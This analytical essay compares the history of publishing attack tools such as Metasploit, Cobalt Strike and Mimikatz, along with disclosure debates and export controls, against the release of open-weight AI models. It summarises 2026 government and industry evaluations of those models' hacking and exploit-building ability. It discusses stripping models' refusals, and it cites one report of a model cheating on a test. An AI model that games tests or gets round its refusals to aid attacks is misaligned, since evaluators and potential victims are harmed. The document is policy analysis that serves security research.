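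SATAN had only reported weaknesses, but Metasploit could use them to break in. Critics said Metasploit let unskilled people attack systems they otherwise couldn't have. Moore answered in *Open-Source Tool Roots Out More Exploits* (Fisher, 2005) that most of its exploits drew on code that was already public. In a few cases Metasploit was the first to publish an exploit for a flaw, but the project then learned that criminal groups had long had one.

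The project's improvements to public exploits weaken this answer. In his own history, Moore describes typical public exploits as useless for professional work and says that the project rewrote all 19 exploits in its second version from scratch, improving most of them massively. An attacker who could have found the original code still gained from a version that worked reliably.

Moore's better argument was that defenders need exploit code. Without it, he told Greenemeier (2006) in *Q&A*, an administrator has to trust blindly that a patch worked, and the makers of intrusion detectors can't create reliable signatures, the patterns their products use to recognize attacks. CRN's *Is The Metasploit Hacking Tool Too Good?* reports that 26 virus scanners failed to detect one of his exploits for Internet Explorer. Privacy International's *In Defense of Offensive Hacking Tools* says such demonstrations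 disprove corporate claims of security.

Moore's experience with vendors also supports the view that publicity gets flaws fixed. In July 2006 he published a new browser flaw every day. He told Greenemeier that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, responded quickly and tested more of its code. Microsoft eventually stopped sending him updates on more than 90 pending problems, and wrote again only after a working exploit for one of them appeared. CRN also credits his exploit for another Windows flaw with making Microsoft release a patch five days early. That case is less clear, because criminals were already using the flaw and Microsoft had other reasons to hurry.

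### When does secrecy help?

Programmers say "there is no security through obscurity," while soldiers say "loose lips sink ships." In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire (2004) tried to explain how both could be right. He sorted disclosures into four cases by how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders, including designers who can improve the system.

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
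|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain: secrecy has little point | Open source: publish |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military: keep it secret | Information sharing: depends on the size of each effect and on who receives the information |

Swire then asked when a hidden defense stays useful. A covered pit may stop the first intruders, but the survivors will warn their friends. In his model, secrecy works best when attacks are few, attackers learn little from each attempt and rarely share it, and the defender can change the defense before the next attempt. Popular software usually doesn't meet these conditions, because attackers can try the same product thousands of times on their own machines and share what they find, while the vendor changes it only occasionally. Swire thought secrecy helps a great deal in surveillance, since people under observation may learn nothing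 about it from one day to the next, according to Shostack + Friends' *Swire on Disclosure* (2004).

Dave Aitel, whose company sold an exploit kit, objected that computer security is fundamentally different from physical security. Aitel (2004) wrote that people notice when someone steals a chair but often don't know that someone has hacked them. The point is fair, but Swire's model can account for it. Defenders who don't notice an attack can't change their defenses before the next one, which is a further reason not to rely on secrecy.

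The model has no numbers, so it can't settle close cases, which include most attack tools. A reliable exploit kit greatly helps both attackers and defenders, so it falls under information sharing. For tools in that category, it may be best to give the information only to defenders, if there is a way to keep it from attackers.

### Rescorla's objection

Swire's open-source case assumes that publicity leads to better software. Eric Rescorla doubted this in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* Suppose a researcher finds a flaw and the vendor announces it with a patch. Many customers install the patch late, and attackers who learned of the flaw from the announcement do an amount of damage, C_public. If the researcher had never found the flaw, attackers might have found it themselves, with probability p. They would have used it secretly for a time, doing damage C_secret, until somebody noticed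 and the announcement followed anyway. Finding and announcing the flaw therefore reduces the expected damage only if

p × (C_secret + C_public) > C_public

If secret use would do one unit of damage and announcing the flaw would lead to three, p has to be above 75%. Rescorla thought that p was usually small and that secret use does relatively little damage because few people know of the flaw. Finding flaws might still be worthwhile if it gradually used up the supply, but he found no clear sign of this in records for several widely used programs.

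Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter answered in 2006 with a study of OpenBSD, an operating system. Over seven and a half years, people reported flaws in its original code at a declining rate, so the supply of flaws seemed to be running down. But OpenBSD's developers care unusually strongly about security, so other vendors may not get the same result. Ozment had also found cases in which several people independently reported the same Microsoft flaw, so the chance that someone else will find a given flaw is not negligible.

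Another reply is that the formula considers each flaw in isolation, but a vendor that expects outsiders to find and publish its mistakes has a reason to make fewer. Automatic updates have also reduced C_public since Rescorla wrote, at least on machines that install them.

For a tool like Metasploit, p matters less because most of the flaws it exploits are already public. The tool affects C_public, raising the damage by bringing in attackers who could not have written the exploits themselves, and lowering it if administrators who test their systems with it install patches sooner.

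### The quarrel of 2019 and 2020

By 2019, many of the disputed tools were used after a break-in, so patching one flaw would not stop them. One was Empire, a free toolkit for controlling Windows computers. Its maintainers updated it and said that criminals and state hackers would keep using it. Richard Bejtlich, a former chief security strategist at the security company FireEye, publicly asked why they were improving it. Miessler recounts the Twitter argument that followed in *comparing offensive security tooling and gun control*. Andrew Thompson of Mandiant, FireEye's incident response business, then wrote that unrestricted release had "no viable justification".

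In *Security community tools help intruders*, Bejtlich accepted that penetration testers use published attack tools to show clients their weaknesses, but he argued that publishing them also saves intruders the work of developing their own. The culprit is harder to identify when anyone could have downloaded the tool. Publication also gives ordinary criminals methods that only a few advanced groups might otherwise have had. He saw little prospect of stopping publication and asked researchers to release instructions for detecting each new tool along with it.

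*Misconceptions Regarding "Offensive Security Tools"* (2019), a reply to Thompson, argued that restrictions fail. The maker of Cobalt Strike, a commercial tool for red teams, vetted its buyers, yet most Cobalt Strike servers on the open internet were running pirated copies. The post also argued that free tools are easier to detect, because makers of security software study the popular ones. Its example was Mimikatz, a free program that extracts passwords from Windows computers. *Should there be restrictions on the release of hacking tools?* (2019), which outlines arguments on all sides, says that Mimikatz led Microsoft to develop Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored passwords. The Cobalt Strike example is less convincing because, although it shows that some people got around the vetting, nobody can count the criminals who never got a copy.

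The defenders of free release also said that criminals would build their own tools if they couldn't download them. *Adding to the Dialogue*, which sides mostly with Thompson, calls this the best argument against him. It replies that criminals have limited time and money, so whatever they spend on tools they can't spend on attacks. It adds that most organizations barely manage basic security and could not act quickly on detection rules for a new tool. Miessler quotes a 2018 survey by the research firm Gartner in which 35% of organizations with a chief information officer had no cybersecurity staff. He suggests that free tools help organizations that can learn from them and hurt the rest.

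More recently, Patrick Fussell, the head of IBM's attack simulation team, has argued that AI weakens the old case for sharing. In IBM's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data*, he writes that turning a published technique into a working attack used to take skill, which gave defenders time to prepare. He says models trained on those publications are now shortening that delay, and he expects specialists to share their best work privately.

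### What would settle the argument?

Much of the dispute was about facts that neither side had. *Adding to the Dialogue* credits Thompson with data from actual break-ins showing that intruders used Empire, Metasploit and Mimikatz, but those data can't establish what the intruders would have done if the tools had not been published. Publication created victims if the intruders would otherwise have given up, but if they would have bought equally good tools, it saved them money and made them easier to detect.

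| Claim | Evidence that would help decide it |
|---|---|
| Defenders use free tools to test themselves | A survey, including small organizations, of who ran a tool and fixed what it found |
| Release makes vendors fix flaws | Time to a patch for similar flaws with and without a public exploit |
| Attackers already have the methods | Traces of a technique in break-ins from before its publication |
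| Release saves attackers development costs | What the same groups used before a release, and how quickly they switched |
| Many defenders never benefit | How many organizations installed detection rules for a tool, and how soon |

Caudill (2020), in *Utilitarian Nightmare*, proposed that researchers judge each tool separately. They would ask whether an attacker of average skill could work out the method without the tool, whether users have had time to install a patch, and whether users could find out if they are exposed without a published tool. On these tests, a scanner for old flaws is easier to justify than an exploit for a flaw with no patch.

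### Control by law

Some governments restricted attack tools without waiting for such evidence. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a 2001 treaty, requires its members to outlaw making or distributing programs designed primarily for computer crime. In a draft titled *Why Offensive Security Needs Engineering*, Sergey Bratus and others note that Germany and the United Kingdom passed laws against "hacking tools", but say they knew of no prosecution of a security researcher under those laws.

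Export controls caused a bigger dispute. In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which about 40 countries coordinate controls on arms and on goods with military uses, added an entry on "intrusion software". Members were worried about companies that sold surveillance tools to repressive governments. The entry defined intrusion software as software that evades monitoring or defeats a computer's protections to take or change data, or to make a program run instructions from outside. It controlled products used to create, deliver or operate this software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself.

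In May 2015 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring a license to export such items to any country except Canada. Researchers objected that an ordinary exploit met the definition of intrusion software, so an explanation of how to write one could count as controlled technology. They feared they would need a license to report a flaw to a foreign vendor, or even to discuss it with a foreign colleague in the same office. After hundreds of mostly critical comments, the department dropped the draft and the United States sought changes to the entry itself.

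In December 2017, Wassenaar's members exempted technology that people exchange to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to incidents. They also narrowed the control on software that operates intrusion software, so that it covered only "command and control" programs, which send instructions to machines an intruder has taken over. The United States adopted the revised controls in a rule that took effect in March 2022, with a broad exception for legitimate security work.

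*Should there be restrictions on the release of hacking tools?* lists two wider objections to legal control. Antivirus programs need some of the same hiding and evasion techniques as attack tools, so it is hard to define what to ban. And if the law exempts penetration testers, criminals will eventually get copies from them. Wassenaar's controls are also a weak check on free tools, because they do not apply to software in the public domain. A company might need a license to sell an attack tool to a vetted customer abroad, while anyone could publish a similar one for free download worldwide.

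## Did published attack tools help attackers or defenders, and does the comparison carry over to models?

Researchers have since studied parts of this dispute by timing vendors' patches, counting attacks before and after someone published a flaw, and searching malware for code copied from free tools. The evidence is much better on attackers than on defenders, because sensors can record attacks but researchers can rarely see the repairs an administrator makes after running Metasploit.

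One testable claim about defenders was that publicity makes vendors patch faster. Four economists tested it in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010). An early version concluded that vendors patch sooner when a flaw becomes public early, according to *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006). The economists shared their data, and the blog Shape of Code (2016) plotted how long flaws from 2001 to 2003 had gone without a patch. The raw curves did not fit the popular belief about publicity. Raw curves can mislead, for example if people report the most dangerous flaws privately and vendors fix those first, so the economists' result depends on how well they corrected for such differences.

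### Does publishing a flaw bring more attacks?

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang studied the attackers' response with 14 honeypots, computers put online only to attract and record attacks. They picked 328 flaws at random from a public database and searched the honeypots' traffic for attempts to exploit those flaws in nine periods of about a week each, between November 2002 and December 2003.

Flaws published without a patch drew an average of 0.74 more attacks per honeypot per day than flaws that stayed secret. Patching a flaw that was already public reduced attacks by 0.48. These averages are fragile. Attackers tried only 44 of the 328 flaws, and the whole increase after publication comes from three observation periods in January 2003. In the five later periods, the difference was small and sometimes negative. In a second calculation, which controlled for lasting differences between flaws, patches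 raised attacks by 0.17 a day. In a third, which also controlled for the passage of time, patches again lowered attacks.

The study also found that first attacks came an average of 16 days after publication when a patch came out with the announcement, and 40 days after publication without one. Arora and colleagues inferred that attackers learn from patches. They acknowledged that honeypots attract mostly crude attacks and cannot show whether an attempt would have succeeded against a real company or what damage it would have done.

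Their paper also contains a simple model of why cheap exploits matter. An attacker pays a fixed cost, C, to write or obtain an exploit, then a small cost, c, for each attempt, and can make at most k attempts. A share s of machines is still vulnerable, and each success brings a gain, g. In slightly simplified notation, attacking pays if

k × (g × s − c) > C

Suppose a hypothetical attacker can make 10,000 attempts at 10 cents each and earns $100 from each success. If the exploit costs $5,000, the attack is profitable only while more than 0.6% of machines are vulnerable. If the exploit is free, the attack stays profitable until that share falls to 0.1%. A free exploit therefore keeps a flaw worth exploiting for longer, as well as letting more people exploit it. Criminals seem to respond to price. *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (2017) reports that exploits in an underground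 market cost between $150 and $8,000 and that high prices hindered their large-scale use.

*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) compared attacks on flaws that finders had announced to everyone at once with attacks on flaws that they had first reported privately. The study was much larger than the honeypot one, using 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms. Attacks on the fully disclosed flaws began sooner and reached more firms, but they also ended sooner, and the total number was about the same.

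In an article for LSE Business Review, Ransbotham and Mitra wrote that attacks ended early because countermeasures came faster, and attackers give up on a flaw once it stops working. They did not conclude that either kind of disclosure was better. The same number of attempts can do different amounts of harm, because an attempt in the first week is more likely to reach an unprotected machine. They also warned that less sophisticated groups may suffer more from early disclosure.

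*Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?*, by Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey, supports private reporting more clearly. It examined markets that pay researchers for reporting flaws. Critics feared that the information would leak, but in two years of alerts, flaws reported through these markets had a lower risk of exploitation, and attacks on them were fewer and spread less widely.

### Does publishing an exploit help attackers more than publishing the flaw?

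These studies mostly concern information about flaws, while the argument over Metasploit was about working code. The seventh volume of Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction* is closer to the latter. Kenna, which sold software for managing vulnerabilities, commissioned a research firm, the Cyentia Institute, to analyze attack records and data from nearly 500 organizations. Of the almost 60,000 flaws published from 2017 to 2020 that the analysis covers, 6.5% had public exploit code, attackers used 3.7%, and 1.3% were in both groups. Attackers therefore used about one in five of the flaws with public exploit code and about one in forty of the rest.

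When exploit code came out before the patch, attacks began an average of 98 days earlier than when the patch came first. The previous volume put the difference at 47 days, according to the security company Duo. Both figures depend on the length of the period the analysts examined, and a longer period gives a larger difference.

Cyentia then looked for benefits to defenders that might offset the earlier attacks. Organizations took an average of 63 days to fix a flaw when the exploit came out before the patch, and 53 days when the patch came first. Makers of detection products also released signatures more slowly when the exploit came first. Less than 0.2% of all recorded attack activity fell on a signature's first day. This suggests that exploit code wasn't just helping defenders notice attacks already under way, since detections should then have jumped as soon as a signature came out.

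Among the flaws that attackers used, those with public exploit code drew nearly 15 times as much attack activity as the others, at six times as many organizations. Kenna Security concluded that releasing exploits before patches harms defenders, and said it had ruled out every other explanation for the earlier attacks. That is too strong, because researchers and criminals both prefer to write exploits for flaws that are easy to use and affect popular software. An exploit that comes out before the patch may also mean that nobody warned the vendor, which would delay detection signatures even if nobody had published code.

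In the first volume of the series, Cyentia reported that detected attacks rose fivefold when exploit code came out. A before-and-after change like this is harder to attribute to the popularity of the flaw. The flaw's announcement may still explain part of the rise, because half of all exploits appeared within two weeks of the announcement.

Kenna reported slower repairs and Mitra and Ransbotham inferred faster countermeasures, but they could both be right, since a firm can block a known attack at the edge of its network long before it has patched every machine. On the evidence so far, publishing an exploit before a patch probably helps attackers more than defenders. It is unclear whether the same is true of exploits published after the patch, because nobody has measured how many administrators use them to find machines they missed.

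### Which attackers used free tools?

Paul Litvak, a researcher at the security company Intezer, traced free attack tools to the groups that used them. Litvak (2020), in *VB2020*, describes a program that turned dozens of free code libraries into patterns and searched malware for them. According to The Daily Swig's *Malware cartographers offer their insights* (2020), he checked 80 projects against thousands of samples that security companies had linked to particular groups. He added 29 script-based tools from the companies' reports.

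Litvak found users at every level, from ransomware gangs to government agencies, and sorted them into three tiers. The least skilled pasted in code they barely understood and often left incriminating text in it. A middle tier, mostly criminals, understood the tools well enough to customize them. The most sophisticated groups, often working for states, built free components into their own toolsets. Litvak thought criminals had more reason to borrow, because a government can pay for its own development.

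The espionage group Turla used Metasploit for a different reason. If its first step into a network failed, the victim would find only a tool that anyone could have used. But borrowed code can also expose a group. Intezer searched for one common library and found many tools that security products had almost entirely missed. The tools belonged to Lazarus, a group with links to North Korea.

Intezer's *Turning Open Source Against Malware* (2020) found a steady rise in references to free attack tools across thousands of reports dating back to 2015. Part of that rise may come from security companies writing more reports or naming tools more often. Like Thompson's data from break-ins, Intezer's data show that attackers adopted the tools widely, but not what they would have used instead. Litvak doubted that the complete remote-control kits did much good, but told The Daily Swig that hard data on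 the benefits of free tools was still missing.

### Cobalt Strike

Cobalt Strike, a paid tool since its release in 2012, lets a red team control the machines it has broken into and imitate a real intruder. Its maker vetted buyers, but criminals used cracked copies to keep their access to victims' networks and to spread ransomware. MITRE's *Obtain Capabilities* (2020), part of a public catalog of attackers' methods, lists cracking trial versions and stealing licenses among the ways attackers get such tools.

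The security company Fortra bought the product in 2020. That year, unaltered copies accounted for 13.5% of the attackers' control servers that the intelligence company Recorded Future identified. Recorded Future recognized them by default settings, such as a preconfigured security certificate, so it would have missed copies whose users had changed those settings.

In April 2023, Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, a group through which health organizations share information about threats, began legal and technical action against cracked copies of Cobalt Strike. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) explains that the company's investigators had usually targeted the control servers of one malware family, but this time worked with a product's owner to remove illegal copies of a legitimate tool. The partners searched for servers running cracked copies and sent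 takedown notices to their hosting companies, automating much of this work. Cybersecurity Dive describes the partnership as one of many efforts by companies and law enforcement against abuse of Cobalt Strike. In June 2024, Britain's National Crime Agency led an international operation against servers running unlicensed copies.

Two years after the campaign began, Fortra's *Stopping Cybercriminals from Abusing Cobalt Strike* reported that the number of unauthorized copies observed in the wild had fallen by 80%. The partners had also seized more than 200 malicious domains. Fortra's *Cobalt Strike Takedown Effort Cuts Cracked Versions by 80%* (2025) reported that a malicious server in the United States now lasted less than a week.

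The 80% is the vendor's own figure, and it counts copies that the partners could see. Criminals may have hidden their servers better or moved to other tools, including the free ones on Litvak's map, so the number of break-ins may have fallen by much less. Even so, the campaign made a leaked tool harder to use without recovering any copies from criminals' computers, which undermines the argument that control is pointless once copies have leaked.

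### Mimikatz

Nobody could take similar action against Mimikatz, the free password extractor. The French programmer Benjamin Delpy released it in 2011 to show that Windows kept the passwords of logged-in users in memory, where an intruder with administrator rights could recover them. Attackers adopted it quickly. Litvak's team included it among the tools whose code they looked for in malware, and the NotPetya malware, which crippled companies around the world in 2017, used code derived from Mimikatz.

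Microsoft also changed Windows so that, from 2013, new versions no longer kept readable passwords in memory by default. In 2015 it added Credential Guard, although administrators at first had to switch it on.

Mimikatz provides the best evidence that a free tool forced a lasting security improvement, but the improvement was slow and uneven. Attackers could use the tool on the day it came out, while defenders waited years for a redesign and then had to buy or configure newer systems to benefit. Microsoft might have made the changes anyway, perhaps later, in response to attacks with private tools.

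### How a model differs from a published tool

Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that the lessons of software disclosure apply to AI in general. A model that writes exploits is more like the older attack tools than most AI is, but it differs from them in several ways. Some of these differences also exist between a single exploit and a toolkit like Cobalt Strike or Mimikatz.

| Feature | Published exploit | Attack toolkit | Open-weight model |
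|---|---|---|---|
| What makes it useless | A patch for one flaw | A redesign of the systems it attacks | No single repair |
| Traces it leaves | A fairly constant attack pattern | Default settings and reused code | Different code on each run |
| Skill it requires | Enough to choose a target and run it | Enough to conduct an intrusion | Less as models improve |
| Help with repair | Shows whether a patch works | Tests detection and response | Can also write the patch |
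| Can its maker recall it? | No | No | No |

Mitra and Ransbotham found that the total number of attacks was the same under both kinds of disclosure, because attacks on any one flaw eventually stop. A model remains useful because its users can point it at new software or the next set of patches. In the formula, an exploit lowers the fixed cost C for one flaw, while a capable model lowers it for every flaw it can help exploit. Kenna's comparison of exploits released before and after a patch doesn't apply to models either, because no patch exists for a model. Toolkits are the better precedent, since Cobalt Strike also kept working regardless of which flaw an intruder had used to get in.

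The argument that free tools are easier to detect carries over poorly to code that a model writes from scratch. Recorded Future could find Cobalt Strike servers because their operators had left the default settings in place, and Intezer could find Lazarus tools because the group had reused a library. A model can write a different program for each attack, so a signature for one may not match the next. The argument still applies if the model runs Metasploit or Mimikatz. Defenders can also watch for behavior instead of code, because an intruder has to read passwords from memory or send stolen files out of the network no matter who wrote the program.

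A model might make the most difference to Litvak's lowest skill tier. A novice who pastes in code without understanding it could ask a model to adapt the code and remove the incriminating text, which would bring them closer to the middle tier. A small organization without security staff could get the same kind of help, but it would need someone to ask the questions and authority to change its systems. Attackers don't need permission, and they don't have to wait for a maintenance window, the scheduled downtime in which a company can safely update its machines.

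Models can write patches, which no earlier attack tool could do, and this is the strongest reason to expect a better outcome from them. It would help most where the vendor is slow or no longer exists. But organizations can also be slow to install patches. Kenna found that organizations fixed half of their flaws in Google and Microsoft products within about 22 days, but took about 900 days to do the same for Linux and SAP software. It credited automatic updates for much of the faster patching of Google and Microsoft products. A model that writes patches quickly does little for an organization that takes years to install them.

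The ability to write patches is also more relevant to judging the release of a model's weights than the removal of its refusals. A request to repair code seldom looks malicious, so a model with its refusals intact would probably write most of the same patches. It would be more likely to refuse to write an exploit to test the patch.

The campaign against illegal copies of Cobalt Strike depended on two conditions that a stripped model usually doesn't meet. First, Fortra owned the software and could call the copies illegal, whereas developers of open-weight models generally permit people to modify them. Second, Cobalt Strike has to communicate with a server on the internet, where investigators can find it, whereas a model can run on a private machine that never contacts the victim. Investigators can still seize the servers an attacker uses for the break-in, which stops that operation, but the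 attacker can keep using the model.

Cracking Cobalt Strike and removing a model's refusals both lift a restriction from an existing product without making it more capable. But Fortra's vetted customers already had the full product, so cracked copies mainly served people Fortra would have turned away. A model's refusals depend on how a request looks, so they can stop an honest penetration tester as well as a criminal. The harm from cracked copies is therefore weak evidence about the added effect of stripping a model, though it shows that criminals will go to some trouble to get a professional tool.

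### Which lessons transfer?

The finding that carries over best to models is that attackers adopt useful free tools, whatever their makers intended. Attackers with small budgets gain the most from these tools, and they will probably gain the most from models too. Establishing how many of these attackers would have managed with something else is as hard for models as it was for Metasploit.

The benefit of giving defenders a head start also carries over to models. Kenna recommended leaving more time between a patch and the release of exploit code, and praised Google's Project Zero for giving users an extra 30 days to install patches before it published full details. A developer could similarly let the makers of important software use a model before anyone can download it. This would protect only the software that somebody checks in time, and only if customers install the resulting patches before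 the model's release.

Mitra and Ransbotham's finding that full disclosure left the total number of attacks unchanged is not reassuring about models. They also found that full disclosure sped up attacks more in periods when people were reporting many flaws at once, and suggested that attackers may deliberately concentrate on such periods, when security staff have too much to do. A model that finds flaws in large numbers could make those periods longer and more frequent, even if most of its users are defenders.

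## How much attack capability does a stripped open model provide?

Criminals adopted Metasploit and Cobalt Strike because the tools worked. Whether stripped models work as well for them depends first on what the original models can do, since stripping only gives access to abilities a model already has. In the second half of 2026, government institutes, companies and researchers tested several large open-weight models on attack tasks. They mostly ran the models as released, so their results measure the effect of releasing the weights. The additional effect of stripping depends on how often those models refused and how much removing the refusals damages them.

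### Short tasks and a simulated network

AISI's July 2026 comparison used two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill such as breaking into a website, defeating weak encryption or reverse engineering. AISI graded the tasks by the experience a person would need. Eighteen require a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 require one to three years in the field, 19 require three to ten years, and eight require more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task.

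GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest closed models of four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In AISI's internal tests of models released between January and September 2025, open models had been six to ten months behind closed models.

The other test was a cyber range, a simulated network for practicing attacks. AISI's range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company with about 20 machines in four sub-networks. The attack takes 32 steps, each depending on earlier ones, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. A model starts with access to the network and has to plan and carry out the rest alone. It gets 100 million tokens (words and word fragments that it reads or writes) per run, and AISI averaged the results of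 ten runs.

GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled. It got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released a little under seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a seven-month-old model that was not among the best at hacking when it was released. AISI considers the range results weaker evidence than the short-task results because it has only a few ranges. It also could not tell whether a stalled model lacked the skill for the next step or had lost track of a long operation. A human operator could help a model keep track of the operation, but could not easily supply an exploit that neither could write.

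The open models were much cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. V4-Pro's runs achieved less, however, so the short tasks that both models in a pair always solved allow a fairer comparison. On those tasks, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task against $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro cost $0.28 against $12.50 for Opus 4.5. People who run a stripped copy pay for their own or rented hardware, so their costs will differ. But cheap attempts suit the criminal Zhuo and colleagues described, who can fail against most targets and still make money.

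CAISI tested GLM-5.2 separately and also placed it level with Opus 4.6. CAISI combines many tests into one scale, on which a gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, raising a 50% chance to 91%. Among the individual tests, GLM-5.2 scored 21% on ExploitBench, the set of 41 Chrome vulnerabilities, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Mythos Preview. On 285 hacking puzzles, it scored 39%, compared with 71% for GPT-5.5 and 66% for Mythos Preview. A different closed model led each test, so how far an open model trails the frontier depends partly on which skill the tester picks.

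### From Kimi K3 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

GLM-5.2 was the most capable open model at hacking for about a month. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on its own servers and said it would release the weights later. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached an average of step 17 of 32 in The Last Ones, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models. K3 finished all 32 steps in one of ten runs, while two closed models had done so in six and seven of ten.

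K3 was further behind at building exploits. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2 (CAISI's earlier figure of 21% shows roughly how much such scores vary). K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker run any instructions on the target. The leading models achieved it in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. The company had trained it specifically to find vulnerabilities by letting it practice in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai reported a score of 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, which was higher than that of Anthropic's Fable 5. Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks because of these abilities. Fasano and colleagues note that CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model in computer security.

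Japan's AI Safety Institute, a separate body from the British one, nearly reached the opposite conclusion. On October 2 it had reported that advanced exploit-writing had spread to open models only to a limited extent. It then gave GLM-5.3 the same 41 ExploitBench tasks, as described in 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese news report. GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points out of 16, below GLM-5.2's 2.80. According to the logs, it had never submitted any code for grading in 32 of the tasks. After the institute changed three settings that control how the model's reasoning is switched on and carried from one step to the next, GLM-5.3's average rose to 8.34, while GLM-5.2's rose only to 3.37.

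With the new settings, GLM-5.3 reached the highest of the benchmark's five levels in eight tasks and achieved arbitrary code execution in seven of them. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 reached that level in one task and GLM-5.2 in none. Opus 4.8's average of 5.22 points came from the earlier round, so the comparison may favor GLM-5.3 somewhat. GLM-5.3 took about 74 hours on all 41 tasks, which would have cost an estimated $679 at Z.ai's prices. CAISI gave the model a higher score, about 9.8 points, but it counted the best of three attempts at each task, while the Japanese institute allowed only one.

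Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with its own Mythos Preview, which it had reserved for trusted defenders in April. Fasano and colleagues report that GLM-5.3 built a working browser exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%), a difference small enough that it could easily be chance. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, but it gains nothing by telling customers that a free model nearly equals one of its best. The Japanese and American government results also show a large improvement from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3.

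Longer attacks were still harder for open models. The AI security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 scenarios based on real incidents, each requiring several dependent stages. The model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026). It used one compromised application to reach internal services, worked across several machines, and repaired its own scripts when they failed. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models. Irregular's earlier *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that the previous model did best on short technical tasks.

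In another test, the research group Epoch AI targeted a real product, the Firefox browser. Mozilla publishes the code of Firefox security fixes before most users receive the update. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 worked backwards from these fixes to build exploits that need one click from the user. It did this for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) adds that the model worked autonomously and that Firefox has more than 200 million users. The fixes pointed the model to the flaws, so the experiment shows that it can exploit known flaws in a real browser, but not that it can discover new ones.

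The newest result is for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released in October 2026, with the weights following in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the model did about as well as Anthropic's Mythos 5, released in June, on three new ranges with stronger security than AISI's earlier ones. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range.

In July, AISI cautioned that its estimate did not predict whether open models would repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. GLM-5.3 has since repeated much of the April jump in exploit building, and K3.1 Pro has matched an even newer closed model on long attacks. Both did so within about half a year.

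### Why estimates of the gap differ

Published estimates of how far the best open models trail the best closed ones range from three to seven months. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that GLM-5.3 scored as well on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared general ability and estimated that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind in December, and that the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

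| Test | Open model | Level it matched | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| Combined US government cyber score | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| Epoch AI's cyber index | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Best closed models of the time | 6–7 months |
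| Three new UK ranges | Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 4 months, or 5 until the weights came out |
| General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | Best closed models of the time | 93 days |

Some of the variation comes from differences between tasks. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks and nearly seven on a long attack, probably because small weaknesses add up over many steps. A model that completes each step 98% of the time would finish a 32-step attack in 52% of runs, but at 96% it would finish in 27%.

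The size of the gap also depends on the date you count from. It grows by a month every month until a new open model appears, then shrinks. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, say Epoch's figure compares today's best open model with the closed models of six to seven months ago. If Epoch counted back from October, GLM-5.3 matched the closed models of March or April. Counting from GLM-5.3's release in August would then give a gap of four or five months, in line with AISI's figures and Anthropic's comparison to Mythos Preview. If Epoch instead counted back from August, its estimate really is longer than the others.

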